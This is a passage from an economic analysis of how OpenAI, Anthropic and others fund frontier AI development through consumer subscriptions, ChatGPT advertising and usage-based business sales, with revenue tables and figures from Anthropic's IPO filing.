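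OpenAI's pricing is better evidence, and so far the price of access has fallen. When the agent Dots launched on September 29, individuals needed the $100-a-month Pro plan to use it. On December 2, OpenAI added it to the $20-a-month Plus plan at no extra cost.

Cost was a major reason for the original restriction. Forlini (2026), in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, asked whether computing bills might end consumer agents, after OpenAI had described Dots as "compute heavy". Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and keeps working while its owner is asleep. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that a limited launch would also help the company learn how people used Dots.

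In November, OpenAI cut the cost of running the agent by sending some of its tasks to models that need less compute than GPT-6 Astra, then the company's best model. One newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on demanding everyday tasks, according to company figures reported in Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). If a month of an agent's work cost $35 on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would lose $15 on every Plus subscriber who used it. At a seventh of that cost, the same work would cost $5, and OpenAI would keep $15 per subscriber.

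Consumers are paying for an agent that can do errands reliably, and OpenAI makes more money when a cheaper model does them. This complicates the idea that consumers will pay for frontier models. The frontier model still matters if the research behind it leads to the cheaper one. In that case, consumers would help fund frontier development while making little use of the newest model.

Competition also holds the price down. Meta launched its own agent, Muse, in September with a free version and paid plans at $20 and $100, and said it expected most people to stay on the free version. By October, Muse had more than 10 million users. It carries no advertising, but Meta took in $63 billion from ads on its other products in the third quarter and can afford to offer an agent for free.

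As in the previous section, the most a consumer should pay for an agent is what it adds over a free one. Suppose Dots saves someone $600 a year and the free version of Muse would save them $450. Dots is then worth $150 a year more than Muse, but the Plus subscription costs $240 a year. That person might still subscribe for the rest of ChatGPT, but not for the agent alone.

Brockman answers that Dots runs on "a much more powerful model", and that people keep calling the current model smart enough until a better one appears. This could well be true of an agent that handles taxes, where one mistake is expensive, but it is less convincing for ordering groceries. The claim about power is also harder to assess now that Dots uses several models. Meta disputes the gap in power too. In October it released Muse Wonder, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the company's first frontier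 model.

Agents might also raise revenue indirectly, by giving people a reason to choose Plus over Go. OpenAI's announcement lists Plus, Pro and the business plans among those that include Dots, but not Go. Each subscriber who stays on the $20 Plus plan for the agent pays OpenAI $12 a month more than one who moves down to Go. Tens of millions of people may be making that choice, so the effect could be large. Lower revenue from Pro could partly offset it, since Pro has lost one of its main attractions. The figure of 100 million subscribers came out the same day Plus users got Dots, too early to reflect either effect.

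### The $100 add-on that Aschenbrenner expected

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much more hopeful. He thought a single large technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. As an illustration, he noted that Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers and asked whether a third of them might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in about $140 billion a year. He argued that an average worker would need to gain only a few hours of productivity a month to justify the price.

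Aschenbrenner's guess at the number of payers was good, if ChatGPT's subscribers can stand in for Office's. More than 100 million people now have a paid ChatGPT account. But the price he assumed was much too high. Even at $20 a month each, those accounts would bring in $24 billion a year, about a sixth of his figure. OpenAI expected fewer than one in a hundred consumer subscribers to be on its most expensive plan.

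His reasoning about productivity may still have been right. A few hours of an office worker's time are easily worth $100, and many people probably save that much time. But the value of the time sets only an upper limit on the price. When several companies sell similar assistants for $20, and others give them away, few people will pay five times as much for a somewhat better one. Employees also have little reason to spend their own money to save their employer time.

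Aschenbrenner's forecast of total revenue was closer. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion, though he had expected a single company to reach $100 billion. Most of it came from businesses rather than individual subscribers.

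## Advertising, and the most that consumers could contribute

Roughly 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying for it. OpenAI can still earn money from them if other companies pay to reach them. What a free user adds to the development budget is then:

*Contribution of a free user = advertising revenue + commissions on purchases − cost of serving that user*

Advertisers pay for each view of an ad, for each click, or for a result such as a sale. ChatGPT's first ads cost about $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents each, according to *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?*, an analysis on the digital advertising site Mobile Dev Memo. If someone buys a $300 television through a chatbot and the shop pays the developer a 2% commission, the developer gets $6.

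That is about what a free user costs for a year. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) put the cost of serving OpenAI's free users at about $4 billion in 2025. They subtracted the $4.5 billion spent on paying users from total inference spending of more than $8 billion. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in the spring to about 900 million in December, so the average free user cost roughly $6 over the year, or 50 cents a month. At 6 cents an ad, about 100 ads would cover the year's cost.

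OpenAI seems to have counted much of this cost as marketing. Sevilla and colleagues infer this from a jump in its reported marketing spending in the first half of 2025. If they are right, a large part of the $5.73 billion in marketing spending in the leaked 2025 accounts was the cost of providing ChatGPT for free, and the company's 43% gross margin excludes that cost.

### From the first tests to a $3 billion run rate

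In May 2024, Sam Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026, the company said it would test ads on some American users, and the ads appeared on February 9, according to a guide by the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). Olson (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, interpreted the change as a sign of financial pressure.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the test had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within two months. That is a run rate, equal to about $8 million a month, but some later coverage, including Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), treated the $100 million as money already collected.

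At first, advertisers had to go through OpenAI's sales staff or an agency. In May, the company opened a website where businesses could buy ads themselves, which let in many smaller firms. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on August 31, announced a run rate of $1 billion, with tens of thousands of advertisers and ads in more than 40 countries. By then, most campaigns used pricing based on clicks or results.

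The newest figure is three times as high. At an industry event in early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that a large shopping day may have inflated the second figure. The $2 billion figure is therefore safer to use.

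OpenAI's total revenue run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, citing the Wall Street Journal, so ads made up 4% of the total, or 6% on the holiday figure. Ad revenue also fell well short of the cost of serving free users. If that cost is still about $6 each, ads covered less than a third of it before the holidays. For now, ads offset part of the cost of free users but contribute nothing to frontier development.

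In the spring, OpenAI told investors that ads would bring in $2.5 billion in 2026. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026) estimated that the company had booked only about $330 million by the end of August and would need to average more than $541 million a month for the rest of the year to reach that target. Even if OpenAI had earned $250 million a month from the start of September, a run rate of $3 billion a year, it would finish 2026 with about $1.3 billion, roughly half its target.

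### How much advertisers might pay per user

Meta shows how much a mature advertising business can earn per user. Mobile Dev Memo puts its revenue per user at $57.03 for 2025, and it has risen since. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion and 3.6 billion daily users, which is $17 per user for the quarter, or $68 a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish revenue per user. Its advertising revenue was about $265 billion in 2024, so if four billion people used its services, it earned about $66 from each.

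ChatGPT's $2 billion comes to less than $2 per free user, which is less than a thirtieth of Meta's figure. The comparison slightly favors Meta, because Meta counts people who visit every day while OpenAI counts anyone who visits in a week, and because ChatGPT's ads had not reached every country. Adjusting for both would close only a small part of the gap.

The gap will probably narrow. Meta has to guess what people want from what they look at, whereas someone asking ChatGPT for a quiet dishwasher under $600 has said what they want and what they will spend. OpenAI's ad system is also new. In April, Mobile Dev Memo estimated that showing ads to every free user worldwide would bring in just over $1 billion a year. OpenAI passed that in August and had doubled it by late November, so the estimate was too low, probably because OpenAI got better at selling ads that lead to purchases.

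The results for advertisers are less clear. OpenAI cites an online shop that took in three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but companies pick their best examples. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* reports that a few days before that announcement, advertising agencies were discussing on LinkedIn how their ChatGPT ads weren't performing. Plenty of ChatGPT use also gives advertisers little opportunity to sell, since a student who wants help with an essay, for example, may not be about to buy anything.

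Where users live will also hold down average ad revenue per user, because advertisers pay far more to reach people in the United States and Canada than elsewhere. Most of ChatGPT's future users will live outside those two countries, and Mobile Dev Memo assumes that only 10% will live in them by 2030. A service can therefore double its users while its ad revenue grows by much less.

### The $100 billion forecast

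OpenAI told investors to expect ad revenue of $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios. It expects to have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026) reports that the company expects average ad revenue per user to rise from $3.50 in 2026 to $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030.

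The last figure, $60 a person, fits if about 1.7 billion people see ads. It can't be an average over all 2.75 billion people, as Mobile Dev Memo takes it to be, because that would bring in $165 billion. OpenAI would have to earn about as much from each person who sees ads as Meta earned per user in 2025. At the original price of 6 cents an ad, it would have to show each of them about 1,000 ads a year, or nearly three a day. If the price fell to 2 cents as OpenAI offered more ad space, it would have to show them eight a day.

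Sevilla and colleagues estimated a much lower range, $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users, by multiplying ChatGPT's roughly 900 million users by OpenAI's own earlier projections of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030. OpenAI's April projection for 2030 was about four times as high per user, although the company had been selling ads for only a couple of months. The Information had earlier reported that OpenAI projected $110 billion through 2030 from people who don't pay, presumably including shopping commissions. The April figures for ads alone add up to more than $190 billion.

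Outside forecasts suggest that OpenAI will earn less than that. WPP Media, part of a large advertising group, expects advertisers to spend $100 billion on generative AI ads worldwide in 2030, according to Axios (2026). OpenAI would need all of it, but Google is likely to take a good share. WPP Media could be underestimating the market, but OpenAI will probably miss even its first-year target by about half, so the lower range is a better basis for planning.

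### Trust and time spent

Altman also said in 2024 that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". The obvious worry is that advertisers will influence the chatbot's answers. Suppose someone asks whether to repair or replace a broken washing machine. The best answer may be to buy a $15 part, but nobody will pay much to advertise next to that advice, while several companies would pay to advertise new machines. A user who suspects the chatbot of favoring advertisers has less reason to rely on it for anything.

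OpenAI replies that it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT tells people. It says that advertisers cannot read private conversations and that users can control how much ads draw on their interests. The company also argues that ads pay for a free service that more than a billion people use. It reports that its measures of trust have "remained strong" as ads have spread, but gives no numbers.

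These promises address pressure from advertisers but do less about OpenAI's own incentive to keep people talking. OpenAI saves money when a subscriber on a flat fee gets a good answer in one message, but it can show more ads to a free user who sends 20. Critics of social networks have long argued that ad revenue rewards companies for taking up as much of people's time as possible. A chatbot could do this in ways that are hard to notice, such as ending every answer with another question.

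Chatbots have one safeguard that social networks lack, because every reply uses compute. In mid-2025, the average ChatGPT user sent about 26 messages a week, so if a free user cost $6 a year, each message cost a little under half a cent. An ad that earns 6 cents pays for about 13 messages, so longer conversations make money only if they show ads at least that often, or every four messages if the price of an ad falls to 2 cents. This is a fairly weak restraint, and it will get weaker as inference becomes cheaper.

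Competition might be a better check on advertising. Anthropic used a Super Bowl commercial to promise that Claude would stay free of ads. The promise costs Anthropic relatively little, since businesses supply most of its revenue, but it gives people who dislike ads an alternative. Few seem to be leaving ChatGPT so far. Its weekly users rose from 900 million to about 1.2 billion between February and December, while ads were spreading, which makes a mass departure unlikely. But people can keep using a service they trust less, and OpenAI has not yet tried anything like the number of ads it would need to earn $60 a user.

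### Subscriptions and ads together

The table combines both kinds of consumer revenue for OpenAI, the developer with the most users and the most available figures. All three cases are illustrations.

The low case is close to ChatGPT today, assuming many subscribers have moved to the $8 plan. In the middle case, the service grows by a third, more people subscribe, and OpenAI earns $10 a year in ads and commissions from each free user, about five times what it earns now. In the high case, OpenAI meets its own forecasts of 2.75 billion users and $100 billion of ad revenue, and has the 220 million paying users that The Information reported it was projecting for 2030. This case also requires them to pay an average of $20 a month, though the average price has probably been falling.

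| OpenAI, per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.6 billion | 2.75 billion |
| Subscribers | 90 million | 150 million | 220 million |
| Average monthly price | $10 | $12 | $20 |
| Subscription revenue | $10.8 billion | $21.6 billion | $52.8 billion |
| Ads and commissions | $2 billion | $14.5 billion | $100 billion |
| **Total consumer revenue** | **$12.8 billion** | **$36.1 billion** | **$152.8 billion** |
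| Gross margin on subscriptions | 43% | 55% | 70% |
| Cost of free users, at $6 each | $6.6 billion | $8.7 billion | $15.2 billion |
| **Left for development** | **about zero** | **$17.7 billion** | **$121.8 billion** |

The bottom row is the gross profit on subscriptions plus ad revenue, minus the cost of free users. It is a high estimate because it leaves out the cost of selling ads and all other marketing and administration.

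In the low case, consumers pay for no development. In the middle case, they would have covered most of OpenAI's $19 billion budget for 2025 but would cover only about a third of the $50 billion it may spend in 2026.

The high case would provide $122 billion, more than twice the estimated development budget of $50 billion for 2026. But it depends on revenue that OpenAI hopes to have in 2030, and the budget will grow before then. The $122 billion would cover development in 2030 only if spending grew by no more than about 25% a year from 2026, and it has recently been growing by 150%. The high case also depends almost entirely on advertising. If ads brought in $15 billion instead of $100 billion, and everything else in the high case came true, about $37 billion would be left for development, less than the estimated budget for 2026.

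### Two yardsticks

OpenAI expects its revenue to exceed $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The Information puts the forecast at $284 billion, including $102 billion from ads, which would be 36% of revenue. If 220 million subscribers paid $20 a month, they would supply another 19%, bringing the consumer share to about 55%. Businesses currently supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, so on these assumptions the company would become more dependent on consumers, mostly through ads, which now supply about 4% of its revenue.

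OpenAI has projected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026. To reach $284 billion by 2030, its revenue would have to grow nearly 70% a year for four years. The company has grown faster than that before, but its run rate barely changed in October and November. The forecasts at least show what OpenAI believes it needs, but Martin Peers of The Information has suggested that the company stop giving investors forecasts as far out as 2030. He quotes the investor Jim Chanos, who thought the projections might be "just guesses".

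In research dated November 10, 2025, JPMorgan calculated that a 10% return on AI investment across the industry could require $650 billion in annual revenue, or $35 a month from every iPhone user, according to a later summary by J.P. Morgan Asset Management. OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* gives the unrounded amount as $34.72 and says the calculation covers investment through 2030. At that price, raising $650 billion a year would take about 1.56 billion people, close to the usual estimate of 1.5 billion active iPhones. The figure is useful for comparing consumer revenue with the cost of the investment, though JPMorgan was not proposing that iPhone users pay it, and businesses could pay much of the total.

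| | Annual revenue | Per iPhone user, per month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's consumers, low case | $12.8 billion | $0.68 |
| OpenAI's consumers, middle case | $36.1 billion | $1.93 |
| OpenAI's consumers, high case | $152.8 billion | $8.16 |
| JPMorgan's requirement for the industry | $650 billion | $34.72 |

If Google, Meta and other companies together earned as much from consumers as OpenAI does in its high case, the combined total, including OpenAI's share, would be about $306 billion a year from direct payments and ads. That is still less than half of JPMorgan's figure.

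The requirement has probably risen since. In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected the largest cloud companies to spend $533 billion on capital investments that year. By June, JPMorgan's forecast was $650 billion for 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion for 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Unless ads in chatbots become about as lucrative as ads on Facebook and Instagram, businesses will have to provide most of the revenue needed to justify this spending.

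## Selling AI work to companies by usage

A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same however much work the model does. Most companies buy AI differently. They pay for the work itself, much as they pay for electricity, so the developer's revenue depends on how much work they hand over:

*Usage-based revenue = customers × tasks per customer × tokens per task × price per token*

A software company that charges its customers per employee grows mainly by signing up more of those employees, including those at new customers. A developer that charges by usage can also grow when its existing customers give the model more tasks, or longer ones.

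### From a question to a day's work

An agent uses far more tokens than a chat because it works in steps, and the model has to reread much of the material at each step. Suppose a chat consists of a 1,000-token question and a 500-token reply, while a coding agent takes 100 steps to fix a bug in a large program. If the agent reads 50,000 tokens of code and test results and writes 4,000 tokens at each step, the job takes 5 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. The table shows what the chat and the coding job would each cost at Anthropic's rates for late 2026, as listed by Sacra.

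| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One question | One agent job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.007 | $14 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.014 | $28 |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $0.035 | $70 |

The agent job costs 2,000 times as much as the question. The real gap would be somewhat smaller because Anthropic charges less for text that the model has recently read.

Someone used to paying $20 a month for software may find $28 for one job expensive, but an employer is more likely to compare it with wages. If the job would have taken a programmer a day, at the $800 assumed earlier, the Opus bill is 3.5% of the cost of doing it by hand. Having the programmer spend an hour checking the result would bring the total to $128.

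The employer also has a good reason to buy the better model. Moving this job from Sonnet to Opus adds $14 to the cost, far less than the $280 that a more reliable model was worth in the earlier 50-step example.

The prospectus Anthropic published for its stock market listing includes figures on how widely spending varies between users. According to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese technology site's reading of the October version, people on the Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter. The top 5% of Claude Enterprise users, who did use Claude Code, spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. That is roughly 9% of what a programmer costs at $800 a day. These are the heaviest users, so a typical Claude Code user spends less.

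A company with 1,000 employees on the plan, none of them using Claude Code, would pay up to $75,000 a month. If 50 of those employees became heavy Claude Code users, the bill would nearly double, to about $146,000, without Anthropic signing up any new customers or users.

### Anthropic's customers

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $13.06 billion from usage charges and $3.22 billion from subscriptions. The subscription figure includes company plans as well as Claude Pro and Max, so individual subscribers provided less than a fifth of revenue. Anthropic does not publish their exact share. Subscriptions have grown slightly faster than usage charges, rising from 17% of revenue in 2025 to 21% in the first nine months of 2026.

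The best evidence that existing customers drive growth is net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Rijo puts Anthropic's figure at about 900% at the end of September, meaning its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. The calculation leaves out individual subscribers because their fixed fee doesn't reflect how much they use Claude. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year. If the two measures are roughly comparable, customers from a year earlier supplied about three-quarters of the latest revenue.

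In the year to September 30, the number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900. Some were existing customers whose spending had passed the threshold. More than 1,900 customers spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million.

According to Sacra's account of the November amendment, the 11,900 large customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue over those 12 months, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of roughly $230 each, so the average large customer brought in nearly 10,000 times as much revenue as the average small one.

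Anthropic still depends heavily on a few buyers, but less than it did in 2025, when two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, although the five largest together supplied about a quarter.

The big cloud companies handled about 11% of Anthropic's sales in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. This arrangement is convenient for customers that already have a contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and it gives Anthropic the use of those companies' sales forces. In return, the cloud companies take a cut. Amazon and Google received $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025, or about 16 cents per dollar, according to a Reuters calculation reported in 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. At that rate, Anthropic would have paid about $1.25 billion in the first half of 2026. The cloud companies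 can also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms while selling competing models of their own.

### What business customers leave for development

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on compute, so investors had to pay for most of the compute. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute, enough to cover that dollar and leave $1.08 for salaries, marketing and everything else. The ratio counts all of Anthropic's compute, including what it uses to train new models, so it measures how far customers' payments cover development and inference together.

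*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports the company's explanation that revenue grew faster than the cost of compute it had committed to in advance. The same commitments would hurt Anthropic if sales fell. If a developer owes $1 billion for compute and takes in $2 billion, a one-quarter cut in customers' usage would reduce its revenue to $1.5 billion, but it would still owe $1 billion.

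In the third quarter, the ratio fell to $1.72, mainly because of expensive short-term compute. If the ratio had stayed at its second-quarter level, compute would have cost about $1.7 billion less.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives enough figures to fill in the funding identity for the first half of the year. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving paying customers. Kahn describes a further $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for research and development, but Anthropic's entire compute bill for the half was about $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion probably covers all research and development spending, including salaries, which would also fit the operating loss of $693 million. The table uses this interpretation, and Anthropic's administrative and other costs are calculated by subtraction.

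| Per $100 of revenue | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $15 | $57 |
| Sales and marketing | $23 | $44 |
| Administration and other | $7 | $12 |
| **Left for development** | **$55** | **−$13** |
| Research and development | $60 | $147 |
| Operating loss | $4 | $160 |

Anthropic's customers paid for more than nine-tenths of its development, while OpenAI's paid for none. The gap exaggerates the advantage of selling to businesses, because the figures cover different periods and OpenAI's revenue has since grown a great deal. The two companies also count cloud sales differently, but a gap this large is hard to explain by accounting alone.

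### How individuals bring Claude into their firms

Anthropic keeps its consumer service largely because individual users help it find business customers, even if they supply little revenue themselves. Its accounts reflect this by recording the compute used by free users under sales and marketing, along with advertising, marketing staff and the cloud companies' cut. That category came to $3.81 billion in the first half of 2026. If the cloud companies took about $1.25 billion of it, free use, advertising and staff together cost around $2.5 billion.

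Prosumers are especially useful to Anthropic because they already use Claude for professional work. A programmer might start with a $20 plan, then persuade colleagues to try it. The team then buys company accounts, and eventually the firm connects Claude Code to its own systems and pays for every token. Anthropic says in its prospectus that much of Claude's spread has happened this way, and that programmers matter most because their colleagues trust them to judge technical tools.

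This lets Anthropic keep its sales force relatively small. At the end of September it had about 5,300 employees and had taken in more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous 12 months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Much of that increase came from existing customers spending more, so prosumers can't account for all of it.

A subscriber can therefore be worth much more than the subscription fee. Suppose one in 1,000 people on the $20-a-month plan eventually brings in a company that spends $1 million a year. Those 1,000 people pay $240,000 a year, about a quarter of what the company pays. Anthropic has not published the real rate at which subscribers bring in companies, and it warns investors that free users may never become paying customers. Free access could also take sales from the paid plans.

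### Who gets scarce compute

Anthropic says customers have wanted more compute than it can supply. It doesn't disclose how it divides its compute among them, but its prices show which customers it has most reason to favor.

Suppose a block of compute can produce $100 worth of tokens at list price. A company paying by usage would pay Anthropic $100 for those tokens. One heavy subscriber on a $20 plan might use the whole block, while ten light subscribers on the same plan who each used a tenth of it would pay $200 in total. When compute is scarce, Anthropic therefore has little reason to cut off ordinary subscribers but a strong reason to limit the heaviest ones. Free users bring in no immediate revenue, so their access depends on how much Anthropic values them as marketing.

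Anthropic's behavior is consistent with these incentives. 极客公园 notes that the company organizes its research priorities, product plans and marketing around business use. Anthropic has also changed how much subscribers can use Claude, and concedes that further changes could hurt its reputation. Some users have accused it of not being open enough about such changes. It spent heavily on short-term compute in the third quarter, which suggests that it would rather pay a high price for more capacity than turn away work, though some of that compute may have gone to research.

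Favoring companies has a drawback, because the heavy users who hit the limits include many of the prosumers who bring Claude into their firms. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a competitor with a larger consumer business could win over individuals first and then sell to their employers. OpenAI, with 1.2 billion weekly users, is the obvious candidate.

### OpenAI moves toward business

On December 3, 2026, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that the company's main measure of success would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report. This measure counts future money for less than money received now. At a discount rate of 20% a year, for example, $100 that arrives in two years counts as $69. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy" because their number still has to turn into revenue, and said most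 projects should aim for results within about six months.

The change would also affect who gets compute and new features. Faisal (2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*) quotes Brockman's hope that greater efficiency will let OpenAI "put compute to revenue-generating purposes". According to the memo, OpenAI would also sometimes build first for "people and companies who can pay for a new capability". Neely (2026, *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*) reads this as a change in whom OpenAI builds for, although the free and cheap plans will stay.

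OpenAI had reasons to hurry. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed it in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. At the end of November, OpenAI's run-rate revenue was $50 billion, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter, which implies a target of around $62 billion. OpenAI replied that its enterprise run-rate revenue had doubled in the third quarter, but the shortfall appeared in October and November, after that quarter had ended.

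Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the slowdown to the company's newest models. Cheaper models may also have contributed. If a customer moved its work from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs about a seventh as much, it would have to do about seven times as much work for OpenAI to earn the same revenue.

Despite OpenAI's emphasis on short-term revenue, Brockman told staff that keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier would be its most consistent investment. He expects those models to be the main basis of its revenue for the next two years. Long-term bets such as drug development will also continue. So OpenAI plans to keep funding frontier development, with more of the money coming from business customers.

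### How easily customers can leave

Usage-based revenue can also fall quickly. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls its revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than Anthropic had taken in during the previous three months. Anthropic had itself committed to $69.8 billion of compute for the following year, about five times what its customers had contracted to buy.

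To close some of that gap, Anthropic offers discounts to companies that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years, but customers have good reasons to refuse. *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the consultancy Forrester, advises buyers to resist long contracts. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make "a three- or five-year bet" when any developer might suddenly overtake the others.

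Customers often buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work to whichever model suits it best, but they also switch for other reasons. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

This freedom to switch may explain part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to causes including users' dislike of recent Opus models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and concerns about how Fable retains data. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expects growth to pick up again, but the figures so far don't clearly support that. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or 23% in three months, about half the growth rate of the third quarter.

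If model quality is the main cause, the slowdown is bad for Anthropic but supports the idea that businesses pay for capability. Customers who moved their work to a competitor's better model would have been rewarding that competitor for its development spending. That gives each developer a strong reason to keep improving its models, even though none can count on keeping the customers it wins.

### Falling prices and surprising bills

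Price cuts are another threat. Anthropic estimates that they reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. With the same usage but no price cuts, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so the cuts explain little of the drop in growth from 144%.

Cheaper models could matter more over time. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 does a task for 40% less than Opus 5. Customers who switch must give it 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as it did before.

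Cordle argues in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that companies will stop buying unless token prices fall, and that lower prices will shrink revenue. He quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that token use will grow 24-fold by 2030, but doubts that cheaper tokens will necessarily increase use enough to make up for the lower prices. He is right that this isn't guaranteed. With 24-fold growth over four years, revenue would rise only if the average token price fell by less than about 55% a year.

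The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling much faster than that, by about 92% a year on Epoch AI's measure. But many customers move to a newer model that costs about as much per token as the old one did, or more, and give it harder work. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while AI prices were falling quickly, so the extra use has so far more than made up for the price cuts. Cordle's case depends on customers running out of work worth giving to a model.

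Some companies already think they are paying too much. In May 2026, *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026) described stories of companies surprised by how much their staff were spending on AI. Willison took these as a sign that people found the tools useful, since large companies were now paying the same per-token rates as software developers. Companies could be paying too much for tools that their staff find useful. An employee who runs an agent all day may find it very helpful without knowing what it costs, and the employer finds out when the bill arrives.

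Forrester says some organizations have already cut back because of the cost. Anthropic's growth since then suggests that most have not, or that others more than replaced the lost spending. But as bills grow, finance departments will want evidence that their companies are getting something in return.

### More code and finished software

Programming is the best place to look for that evidence because the heaviest users of Claude Enterprise are programmers, but it is hard to choose what to count.

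A company can easily count pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. But pull requests vary in size, and a company that counts them gives employees a reason to split their work into smaller ones.

Writing code is also only one part of making software. People must decide what to build, review the changes and test the result, and these steps can delay a release no matter how quickly the code is written.

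The time it takes to finish a whole job is a better measure. In an example from outside programming, Sacra cites the consulting firm PwC, which reported cutting an insurance underwriting process (deciding whom to cover and at what price) from 10 weeks to 10 days. But PwC builds Claude into the services it sells, so it has a reason to publicize successes, and the faster process doesn't by itself show that the insurer earned more or spent less.

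A modest increase in finished work could justify the cost of AI. Suppose a programmer costs $16,000 a month and uses $1,500 worth of AI. The AI pays for itself if it raises the value of the programmer's output by a little over 9%. If the programmer releases 25% more software and the extra releases are as valuable as the rest, they are worth $4,000 to the employer. If they are only a quarter as valuable because few people want them, they are worth $1,000, which is less than the AI costs.

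Counting releases could also understate the benefit. A company may use AI to make the same software with fewer programmers, which lowers its wage bill, or to make each release better without releasing more often. A finance department would probably find a lower wage bill more convincing than a larger number of pull requests.

The delays in review and testing are also an opportunity for AI developers. A company whose staff can't keep up with AI-written code may pay for more AI to check it, which would increase token use again. The company would keep paying only if the checking let it release better software or employ fewer people.

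## Whether a model earns back its development cost

Business customers can bring in a lot of money quickly, but many of them leave when something better appears. A frontier model therefore has a limited time to repay what its developer spent on it. It succeeds if it meets this condition:

*Gross margin × monthly revenue × months of useful life ≥ development cost*

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month at a gross margin of 50%. It makes $500 million a month after the cost of serving customers, so it has to stay useful for at least six months to earn back its development cost.

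*In Defense of Model Lab Profitability* (2026), from the investor's newsletter Clouded Judgement, calls this length of time the "training payback period". The idea comes from a standard measure for software companies, the time it takes to recover the cost of winning a customer. Software companies that do so within 24 months can become very profitable because many customers stay for years afterward, but few frontier models stay at the top for even six months.

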